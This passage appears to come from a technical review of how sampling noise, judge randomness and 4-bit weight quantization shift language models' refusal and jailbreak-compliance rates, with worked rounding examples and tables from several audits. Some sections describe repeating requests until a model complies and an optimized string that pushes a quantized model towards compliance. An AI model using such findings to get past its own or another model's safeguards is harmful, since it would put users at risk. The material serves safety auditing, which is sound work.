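| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

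The seed doesn't affect greedy decoding, so the changes at temperature 0 come from numerical noise and from the judge. All five greedy replies were identical for 73.4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge gave identical replies different labels for 1 of these 643 requests with Llama and 9 of these 154 with Qwen, so the judge alone caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 label changes at temperature 0.

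These greedy figures are far above 0.16%, but the two studies measured change differently. Larsen counted any change among five replies, while Kadadekar compared two. Under Larsen's three labels, a slightly more hedged answer can also count as a change, and nobody checked the changes by hand. Over all 20 replies, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label, or 11.4% if partial compliance is counted as refusal.

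A fairer comparison of numerical and sampling noise uses the same model, requests and judge for both. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often a single reply's label differed from the majority label of the five replies, this time with a larger Llama model as the judge. The labels differed 1.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1, so by this measure sampling made a single test about seven times as likely to mislead. The ratio is approximate because both figures include judge errors and the sampled replies also contain numerical noise.

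Harmful answers were no more common on average when replies varied more. The share of replies that fully complied was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, though Larsen suggests that some of those replies may have been less coherent. The unstable requests, those for which fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, were mostly borderline, as the margin condition predicts. In a keyword-based grouping, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests.

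Sampling also means that an attacker can sometimes get a model to comply by repeating the request. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 replies complied. Larsen estimates that an attacker would need only two attempts for the median combination among these 454. Many of the 454 may involve copyright requests, which models often complied with anyway.

### Noise in measured attack success

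In jailbreak tests, the judge is another source of randomness. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts for which an attack gets a harmful reply. They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, using two versions of Meta's Llama Guard as judges.

Requiring the judge to call a reply harmful ten times in a row, instead of once, lowered the measured attack success rate by 12 to 24 points. The rate did not fall when the judge ran at temperature 0, so the judge's random sampling caused the whole drop. If a judge calls a borderline reply harmful 90% of the time, for example, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is only 35%. Changing the attack's random seed moved the success rate by up to 20 points in most configurations and by 50 in one. But this comparison used only ten prompts,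 so a single changed result moved the rate by 10 points.

The one available comparison of serving setups shows a smaller effect. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a standard set of jailbreak tests, reports that running some models through a hosted service instead of locally changed attack success by at most 1 to 3 points. It describes randomness from GPU computations as "usually negligible". That is reasonable for the average success rate, but the average doesn't show how many individual prompts switched between refusal and compliance.

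There is less evidence on commercial models. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Anthropic models ten times each at temperature 0. The replies were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers did not send harmful prompts because the provider's terms forbid jailbreak testing, so the experiment does not show how often such differences change whether a model refuses.

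## Quantizing the weights: one fixed error for every request

Batching and caching can change a request's arithmetic from one occasion to the next, but the quantization tool fixes the error in the weights when it makes the build. If $W$ is one of the original model's weight matrices, $Q(W)$ is its quantized form, and dequant is the step that turns the stored integers back into ordinary numbers, the error matrix is

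$$E = \text{dequant}(Q(W)) - W$$

When an input $x$ reaches the layer, the layer computes

$$(W + E)\,x = Wx + Ex$$

so rounding changes its output by $Ex$. The matrix $E$ is the same for every text, but $x$ is not, because it holds the activations that the text produces.

### The error in four weights

MLX, Apple's open-source machine learning library, quantizes to 4 bits by default. It takes a group of neighbouring weights, puts the lowest of 16 levels at the smallest weight and the highest at the largest, and spaces the others evenly. For $b$ bits, the step between levels is

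$$s = \frac{\max w - \min w}{2^b - 1}$$

Take a group of just four weights: 0.11, −0.42, 0.27 and 0.70. They span 1.12, so the 15 steps are each about 0.0747 wide.

| Original weight | Level (0 to 15) | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 7 | 0.1027 | −0.0073 |
| −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 9 | 0.252 | −0.018 |
| 0.70 | 15 | 0.70 | 0 |

If a text gives this part of the layer the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the correct output is 0.66 and the quantized output is about 0.635, an error of 0.025. If another text gives the input (1, 0, −0.4, 0), the first weight's error lowers the output by 0.0073 and the third weight's raises it by 0.0072, so the output changes by only about 0.0001.

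A real layer has thousands of inputs, and its activations contain errors from earlier layers. The same build can therefore be nearly exact on one prompt and noticeably inaccurate on another. But it makes the same error each time it runs the same prompt, and it may make similar errors on similar prompts. If $E$ tends to push outputs towards refusal across jailbreak prompts, the refusal rate will rise, and repeating the test will not average the effect away.

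### How each format chooses its levels

Rounding each weight to the nearest level, as MLX does by default, takes no account of the text that the model will process. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, do. They run sample text through the model, record the inputs $X$ that reach each layer, and try to keep the error in the layer's output small:

$$\|(W+E)X - WX\|^2 = \|EX\|^2$$

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) keeps the levels fixed and rounds the weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the rounding error. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart, two weights are 0.14 and 0.23, and their inputs are always equal in the sample text. Rounding to nearest gives 0.1 and 0.2, whose sum is 0.07 too low. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.1, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.27 to 0.3. The sum is now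 only 0.03 too high. But if a new text gives the two weights opposite inputs, 1 and −1, rounding to nearest is off by 0.01 and GPTQ by 0.11.

AWQ protects the weights that multiply large activations. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, multiply such a weight by a factor $c$ before rounding and divide its input by the same factor:

$$Q(c\,w)\cdot\frac{x}{c}$$

AWQ multiplies a weight by $c$ before rounding and cancels that factor afterwards, which divides the largest possible rounding error by $c$, as long as the larger weight does not force the whole group to use wider steps. With levels 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.14 rounds to 0.1, but if AWQ doubles it first, 0.28 rounds to 0.3, which represents a weight of 0.15.

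The effect can be large at low precision. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B, an older open model, to 3 bits and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Rounding to nearest raised perplexity from 10.9 to 23.5. Doubling the weights in the 1% of channels with the largest activations before rounding brought it down to 11.9. Multiplying them by 4 instead gave 12.4, because this widened the rounding steps for more of the other weights. AWQ therefore uses the sample text to search for a good factor for each channel.

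Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can fit its sample text too closely, and that AWQ largely avoids this because it uses only the average size of the activations in each channel. Reducing the error on sample text also does not reliably improve the model on other text. In *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed some of the rounded weights in 3-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B so that one layer's output came closer to the original on the sample text. On other text from the same source, these changes raised perplexity 74% of the time for the AWQ build and 47% of the time for the GPTQ build. Zhao and colleagues point out that a channel may stay near zero throughout the sample, which hides any error in its weights, and then become active on new text. If the sample contains no harmful requests, neither method specifically preserves how the model responds to them.

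GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, offers a family of formats called k-quants. According to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026), these formats divide each block of 256 weights into smaller groups and often round the groups' scales too. In the 4-bit type laid out in Modular's *block_Q4_K*, each block has a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit minimum, and each group has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum. Including the 4-bit weights themselves, a block with eight groups of 32 averages 4.5 bits per weight.

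The popular Q4_K_M build mixes quantization types, storing some matrices in more bits than others. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists it at 4.89 bits per weight for Llama-3.1-8B. The tool can also use an importance matrix, a file computed from sample text that indicates which weights to round most carefully. Two Q4_K_M builds of the same model can therefore have different errors if they were made with different importance matrices.

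MXFP4 uses floating-point levels, which are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6 times a scale (*CertiSum*, 2026). In the *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* by Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), 32 numbers share one scale, which must be a power of two. Hardware can apply such a scale by adding exponents instead of multiplying (*Cruella*, 2026).

For the four weights above, the specification's rule gives a scale of 0.125. The weights become 0.125, −0.375, 0.25 and 0.75, with errors of 0.015, 0.045, −0.02 and 0.05. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), MXFP4 raises the output by 0.09, whereas MLX's default lowers it by 0.025. On (1, 0, −0.4, 0), where MLX's default produces almost no error, MXFP4 raises the output by 0.023.

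The number of bits per weight therefore says little about the error. Four of the five rows below have the same number.

| Format | Weights per scale | How it sets the levels | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLX default | 64 | Evenly, from the smallest weight to the largest | 4.5 |
| GPTQ or AWQ in MLX | 64 | Evenly, but sample text affects the rounded values | 4.5 |
| Q4_K in llama.cpp | 32 | Evenly, with rounded scales and minimums | 4.5 |
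| NVFP4 | 16 | Floating-point levels times an FP8 scale | 4.5 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | Floating-point levels times a power of two | 4.25 |

The figures for NVFP4, a format from NVIDIA, come from *MXCode* (2026).

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared the errors that different quantization methods introduce into the weights of Qwen2.5-3B. The typical error was 9.4% of the size of the weight matrix for the MLX default, 11.5% for GPTQ and 11.8% for MXFP4. Kaya also measured the cosine between errors, which is 1 if two errors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine with the MLX default's error was 0.31 for GPTQ and only 0.11 for MXFP4.

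### A test of 4-bit copies

Audits of quantized models differ on whether quantization makes models refuse more or less. Kaya considered two explanations. The first is that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding might shift a given model's refusal rate in the same direction, so the audits would differ because they tested different models. The second is that the direction might depend on the specific rounding error, so two quantized builds of the same model could shift in different directions.

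The study compared quantized builds of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) with their BF16 originals on the same prompts. The main 4-bit build used MLX's default settings. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting their data, though in a private code repository rather than a public registry.

In the "forced start" test, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, then continued the reply. Kaya took these openings from a copy of each model with the refusal direction removed. In the "free start" test, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. All replies used greedy decoding and had a limit of 128 new tokens.

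A larger Qwen model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked, fully or partly. For the forced start, Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which build had produced which reply. These included every pair whose two replies the judge had labelled differently, plus a random sample of the others.

### What an 8-bit copy changes

Kaya first measured how much the labels change when quantization should have little effect. Regenerating 100 replies from the same BF16 weights gave identical text for the two models tested, so the software added no noise of its own. The 8-bit builds predicted the originals' replies to harmless prompts almost as well as the originals did, but most of their forced-start replies still differed somewhere from the originals'.

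| Model | 8-bit replies identical to the original's | 8-bit churn | 8-bit shift, points | 4-bit churn | 4-bit shift, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

A positive shift means more harmful replies. None of the 8-bit shifts is distinguishable from zero, so a nearly harmless change to the weights produces 3% to 10% churn in this test. Many of the forced replies are close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a small disturbance can change them in either direction.

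The Llama-3.2-3B results show why churn alone is poor evidence that quantization affected safety. The 4-bit build changed the label on 104 prompts, 52 in each direction. With random sampling, two runs of the original weights disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and an original run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4%. In the forced-start test, the 4-bit build behaved much like another sample from the original.

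### Two shifts in opposite directions

When the start of the reply was forced, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. On 68 prompts only the 4-bit build's reply was harmful, and on 33 only the original's was. The rate of harmful replies did not change significantly for the other two models.

The shift for Qwen2.5-3B was 19.4 points under the human labels, three times the judge's figure, probably mainly because replies stopped at 128 tokens. Many began like a refusal, started to comply, and then broke off. Kaya counted these as harmful if they had clearly begun to deliver what the user wanted, while the judge tended to look for harmful content already in the reply. Overall, 38.3% of this model's replies were harmful under the human labels, compared with 21.1% under the judge's.

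The 19.4-point estimate is also much less precise, with a plausible range of 6 to 33 points. The human sample included only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found neither reply harmful, so each of those 25 counts for about 16 prompts. The direction is more certain than the size, since a second automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, found a rise of 11 points.

With only two forced tokens, the compliance rate scored by the judge rose by 6.8 points, about the same as with eight. With no forced tokens, it rose from 1.6% in the original model to 4.3% in the quantized one. With the generic opening "Sure, here is", the rise was 4.3 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

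On the jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B shifted the other way. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a fall of 10.3 points before rounding. On 54 prompts only the original complied, and on 13 only the 4-bit build did. Kaya had first noticed the effect on a separate set of 200 prompts and then confirmed it on these 400. Qwen3-4B had also seemed to shift on the first set, by 10 points towards compliance, but on the second set the shift shrank to 3.8 points and was not significant. Qwen2.5-3B did not shift significantly on the jailbreak prompts.

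The fall does not mean the 4-bit Llama had become better at recognising harm, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5%). Its refusals of plain harmless requests hardly changed. Kaya had not planned the comparison on jailbreak-style harmless requests in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The shift also seems to depend on the model generating its own opening. When Kaya began every reply to the same jailbreaks with "Sure, here is", the 4-bit and original Llama complied at similar rates. This fits the earlier finding that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. The reason Qwen2.5-3B shifted only after a forced start is less clear, because the two tests used different prompts and the generic opening produced no significant shift on the jailbreaks.

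### Errors of the same size but a different pattern

To test whether the specific rounding error caused these shifts, Kaya made altered copies of the two models that had shifted. Each copy stored its weights in BF16 and ran with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

A control for this arithmetic added the real error $E$ to the original weights. It reproduced both shifts, so the rounded weights caused them, not the kernels that process quantized numbers. In Patodiya's cache experiments, by contrast, the quantized execution path caused most of the extra divergence.

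The other copies changed the error's sign, arrangement or size:

- The mirrored copy used $W - E$, so every weight moved by the same amount as in the real build but in the opposite direction.
- Three shuffled copies rearranged the errors within each group of 64 weights.
- Three Gaussian copies replaced the errors with random numbers of the same overall size in each row.
- Two scaled copies used half and twice the real error.

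The four-weight example shows why the arrangement of the errors can matter. With the errors shuffled to (−0.018, −0.0073, 0, 0), the output for the input (1, 1, 1, 1) still falls by 0.025, but the output for (1, 0, −0.4, 0) falls by 0.018 instead of 0.0001.

The table gives the shift in compliance for each copy, in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
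|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added in BF16 | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

There is good evidence that the direction of the shift depends on the pattern and sign of $E$. If each model leaned one way under any disturbance of this size, the shuffled, Gaussian and mirrored errors should all have pushed it in that direction. The six random errors averaged +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, neither distinguishable from zero, and the mirrored error gave an estimate of the opposite sign in both models. The shift also grew roughly in proportion to the size of the real error.

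Neither mirrored result is significant by itself, so it helps to combine each with the real build. If $f(a)$ is the shift when the weights are $W + aE$, then

$$\frac{f(1) - f(-1)}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{f(1) + f(-1)}{2}$$

are the part of the shift that reverses with the error and the part that does not. For Qwen2.5-3B they are +4.6 and +1.6 points, and for Llama-3.2-3B −7.0 and −3.3. The reversing part is clearly different from zero in both models.

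The evidence is weaker for Llama. A general lean towards refusal may account for up to a third of its shift, and the three copies with shuffled errors shifted by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. Unlike Gaussian noise, shuffling within a group keeps the group's total error, as in the example with four ones. That might explain why the shuffled copies resembled the real build more than the Gaussian-noise copies did, but Kaya did not test this.

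Six random errors also give only a rough idea of what a typical error of this size does. One Gaussian error made Llama 6.5 points more compliant, so a random error can have a sizeable effect too. The experiment shows that the build's own error determines which way the refusal rate moves. It doesn't show that rounding is more dangerous than random noise of the same size, or which layers are responsible.

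### A shift that likelihood barely registers

To check whether the 4-bit builds had simply become worse models, Kaya also measured the probability each build assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. With the MLX default, the average log-probability per token fell by 0.144 for Qwen2.5-3B and by only 0.038 for Llama-3.2-3B, yet Llama's forced-start behaviour shifted more. With MXFP4, the drop for Qwen2.5-3B was larger still, at 0.265, but its forced-start behaviour did not shift. Kaya did not run a standard ability benchmark, which might have ranked the builds differently.

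The most striking case is the half-size error in Llama-3.2-3B, which lowered the log-probability by only 0.005, making a typical token about 0.5% less probable. Kaya thinks an ordinary perplexity check would probably miss this change. Yet the model's jailbreak compliance rate fell by 5.8 percentage points, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand tests.

Halving Llama's error cut the likelihood loss to about an eighth but left more than half of the shift in refusal. Felicio's small-error theory would suggest that the loss falls much more than the shift. No standard tool produces a half-size error of this kind, but a build that passes a strict likelihood test could still have a noticeable shift in refusal.

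### The refusal direction predicts little

Refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, so $E$ may plausibly push the activations along that direction. Kaya measured how far each build moved the activations just before it began to generate.

The real errors moved the refusal component in the expected direction in both models, lowering it by 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B and raising it by 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B. The mirrored errors moved it the opposite way in each model. But other builds of Qwen2.5-3B, including MXFP4 (0.61) and one Gaussian copy (0.66), lowered the component nearly as much without becoming significantly more compliant. The 4-bit build also lowered the component by 1.42 on the jailbreak prompts, but its behaviour on them did not shift.

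Across builds, the change in the refusal component correlated with the change in compliance at −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B, which could be chance, and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B, which is barely significant. The Llama copy with twice the error had the largest fall in compliance, but its refusal component moved in the opposite direction from the overall trend. A change along the refusal direction may contribute to the shifts in compliance, but we can't use it to tell which builds will behave differently.

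### Equal bits, different shifts

If the specific error matters, other quantization methods should give different results on the same models, and they did.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLX default | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

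Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model's compliance rate, although it changed 15.8% of one model's labels and 11.5% of the other's. Its extra half bit per weight does not explain the stable rate for Qwen2.5-3B, because an MLX build with groups of 32 also uses 5.0 bits per weight and made that model 4.1 points more compliant.

The similarity between two errors does not predict the shift either. For Qwen2.5-3B, AWQ gave almost the same shift as the default, though the cosine between their errors was only 0.04. That comparison is rough because AWQ rescales the weights. MXFP4 does not rescale them, and in Llama-3.2-3B its error produced a larger shift than the default in the same direction, though the cosine between the two errors was only 0.07. This again suggests that Llama may have some general tendency towards refusal, although AWQ and Q4_K_M did not show it.

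A build can also have a fault that neither likelihood nor refusal rates would reveal. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts and went on to invent the user's next message. None of the other builds that Kaya checked did this. The fault still appeared in 8.5% of replies when the rounded weights ran in BF16, so it came mainly from the weights.

Kaya limits the conclusions to the builds tested. The models were small, each prompt received one greedy reply, and Kaya was the only human labeller. The judge was a 4-bit model from the same family as Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models it judged, and it undercounted harm in the cases Kaya could check. The Q4_K_M builds did not use an importance matrix, so builds that use one may behave differently.

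None of Kaya's measurements predicted which 4-bit builds would shift. No 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. The closest to a significant shift was llama.cpp's 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, whose jailbreak compliance rate was 2.8 percentage points lower than the original model's.

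## What audits of weight-quantized models find about refusal

Audits of different quantized builds disagree, as we would expect if the effect of rounding depends on the model and the build. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reviews the early results. In 2024, Hong and colleagues found that quantization generally harmed trustworthiness less than pruning, which deletes weights, and that Llama 2 models kept or improved their fairness at 4 bits and above. Kumar and colleagues reported the same year that moderate quantization might help a model resist jailbreaks, while heavy quantization made it more vulnerable. Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantized models were more resistant to attacks developed on other models but less resistant to direct attacks.

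### Fifty-one builds of six models

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asks whether an operator can skip safety tests on a quantized model that still scores well on quality. Kadadekar tested 51 builds of six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. The builds are a GGUF series for each model, going down to about 2 bits, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits. Each build received 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The safety prompts covered plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, social bias and common false beliefs. One quality measure, BERTScore, uses a language model's word vectors to compare a reply with a reference answer.

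Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine builds meet this definition, and a tenth, the 2-bit Mistral-7B, narrowly misses it on quality.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore, points | Change in refusal rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
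| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Two more of those 11, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality and refusals together, so a quality check would have caught them. The GGUF builds preserved refusals much better. In the popular Q4_K_M format, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points, as judged by Gemma 3 12B. This agrees with Kaya, who found no significant shift in two Q4_K_M builds.

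The size of the losses depends on how refusals are counted. The table's figures seem to come from matching refusal phrases, because the largest changes by the judge's count were smaller, at 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. By the same count, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, which would remove the Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B from the list. However, Kadadekar reports that using a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, left all ten classifications unchanged. For the Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B, phrase matching and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart.

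### A quality score that rises by eight points

Two different 4-bit methods raised Llama-3.2-1B's score by more than 8 points, which is strange because rounding discards information. Part of the explanation may be that the measure, BERTScore, reflects something other than quality, such as how closely replies resemble the reference answers in length or form. The 2-bit build of Qwen2.5-7B also scored 2.4 points above its reference, and 2-bit rounding is very unlikely to have made the model better.

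A bigger worry is that comparing an AWQ or GPTQ build with its baseline changes the software as well as the weights. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama, which uses llama.cpp, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds with AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ. The baseline for every model is a GGUF build, which is 16-bit for the smaller models and, according to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), 8-bit for the two 7B models. The measurements also come from different times. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026) dates its original version to February 2026 and the AWQ and GPTQ expansion to April.

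Software could affect refusal through the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Safety training uses these markers, and a model given a prompt with missing or different markers may continue the text instead of refusing. Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* lists differences between chat templates among its topics. Rounding can also damage the chat format directly. Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B sometimes invented the user's next message. Kaya cites a paper on this problem by Park and colleagues, *Quantization Breaks the Format*, which concerns models that run on users' own devices.

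Two comparisons suggest that software explains at least part of the losses. AWQ and GPTQ make quite different rounding errors, yet they lowered each model's refusal rate by similar amounts (62 and 68 points for one model, 23 and 21 for another, and 16 and 12 for the third). In Kaya's test, AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original or less often, but the refusal rates of Kadadekar's builds of the same model fell by more than 20 points.

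This evidence is circumstantial. A direct test would run the 16-bit weights in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ builds and count the refusals. Kadadekar loaded such copies, but to look for internal signs of danger, and found that the refusal direction had barely turned in any build (its cosine with the original stayed above 0.97). An operator who moves from Ollama to one of these AWQ builds may well see the full drop in refusals, but the experiment can't show how much of it comes from rounding.

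### A screen based on how refusals begin

Kadadekar also proposes a warning sign, the Refusal Template Stability Index. Models tend to refuse in stock phrases. In builds that had lost refusals, the remaining ones opened in more varied ways and ran longer. The index compares a build with its reference on four features: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the proportion of distinct openings, how evenly the refusals spread across openings, and their average length. Kadadekar scales the size of each change to a number $\phi_i$ between 0 and 1 and adds them up:

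$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger for features whose changes correlated more strongly with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and refusals became 68 tokens longer, giving an index of 0.43. Builds that score 0.10 or more undergo full safety testing. This rule flagged all ten builds in the table and cleared 23 of the 45 builds that had a reference.

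The index has not been validated on outside data. Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 builds on which the index was tested. Refitting the weights with each build left out in turn gave the same result, but the features and cutoff were not chosen again. One feature alone, the proportion of distinct openings, identified nine of the ten. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds scored above the cutoff, so the index may partly detect a change of software. Kadadekar also tried the index on published refusals from JailbreakBench, but those come from two unrelated models, one of which never refused.

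It is also unclear what work the index saves, because an operator has to collect replies to harmful prompts to compute it and could simply count the refusals in them. Kadadekar reports that the change in refusal rate identified only eight of the ten builds. This is puzzling because all ten had by definition lost at least 10 points, and it suggests that the two analyses counted refusals differently.

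### The same method on another model

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that no method is safest for every model. It compares four methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B: AWQ; QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded; and QUIP# and AQLM, which round weights in groups instead of one at a time. The table gives the share of safe replies to 1,067 questions, as judged by Gemma 2 27B.

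| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The number of bits also predicted safety poorly, since Llama was about as safe with AQLM at 2 bits as with AWQ at 4 bits.

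Five linguists also rated the replies of four Llama versions, and the judge agreed with them 92% of the time. In their ratings, the 2-bit QUIP# build raised the share of unsafe replies from 7.4% to 13.5%. It also raised the share of gibberish and repetition from 0.7% to 6.3%, which explains part of the fall in safe replies.

Two other audits tested the same models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and reached different conclusions. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights on 313 harmful requests, in BF16, in 8 bits and in NF4, a 4-bit format with more closely spaced levels near zero. None of the six gave harmful replies more often in NF4. The share of harmful replies fell from 20.4% to 18.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and stayed at 4.8% for Qwen3-4B.

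Prosvirnin and colleagues also measured which words the model's activations favoured just before the reply. In three Qwen models, NF4 quantization made words that signal compliance somewhat more prominent on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. They regard this as a hidden weakness, but it did not lead to more harmful replies in their test.

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, used 300 prompts from each of several benchmarks, and another model judged the replies. For Qwen3-4B, the direction of the change depended on the build:

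| Qwen3-4B | BF16 | 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | Plain 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Complied with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that deception suffered more because its prompts are subtler and often morally ambiguous, which fits the margin condition.

Qwen3-1.7B appeared to change much more. The plain 4-bit build complied with 77.6% of harmful requests, up from 56.7%, but 42% of its replies were highly repetitive, compared with 3% for the original. In one example, the model responds to a request for an insult by repeating a meaningless sentence about insinuation. Such replies are hardly dangerous, and the rise in compliance may largely be due to the judge not classifying them as refusals.

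### Prompts and judges

The choice of prompts can hide or magnify a change in safety. Kharinaev and colleagues built their test from a larger set by keeping questions that GPT-4o rated as likely to be refused, then removing poor ones by hand. AWQ lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score by 0.6 points on the larger set and by 3.6 points on the selected questions. For the 4-bit QUIP# build of Mistral, the loss grew from 1.3 to 5.3 points.

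The language of the prompt can matter even more. Al Hakim and colleagues tested five quantization methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. On a set of harmful English prompts, the attack success rate changed by less than 3 percentage points in every working build. On a multilingual set, the share of safe replies from the GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B was 4.6 points lower than the original model's in English, 8.4 points lower in Korean and 16.5 points lower in Arabic. The original was already weak in Korean and Arabic, and only 15% of its Korean replies were safe. The study counted nonsensical replies separately, so a drop in safe replies could reflect more nonsensical replies, more harmful ones, or both.

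Automatic judges can classify a broken model's output as harmful. After quantization with SmoothQuant, Gemma-7B produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet two classifiers gave it an attack success rate of 100%. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed this and excluded the quantized model, but milder cases are harder to spot.

Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a string of text that would make the plain 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply while the original BF16 model refused. They then added the string to 426 new requests. Judged by matching refusal phrases, the 4-bit model complied with 80% of them. Judged by a trained classifier, it complied with 46%, only 2 points more than without the string. The string had mostly made the model begin its replies with "Sure". The trained classifier was also much more likely to label a reply as compliant than the judge in their main test. Without the string, it labelled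 36% of the BF16 model's replies as compliant, compared with 15% in the main test.

### Fine-tuning and sampling can look like rounding damage

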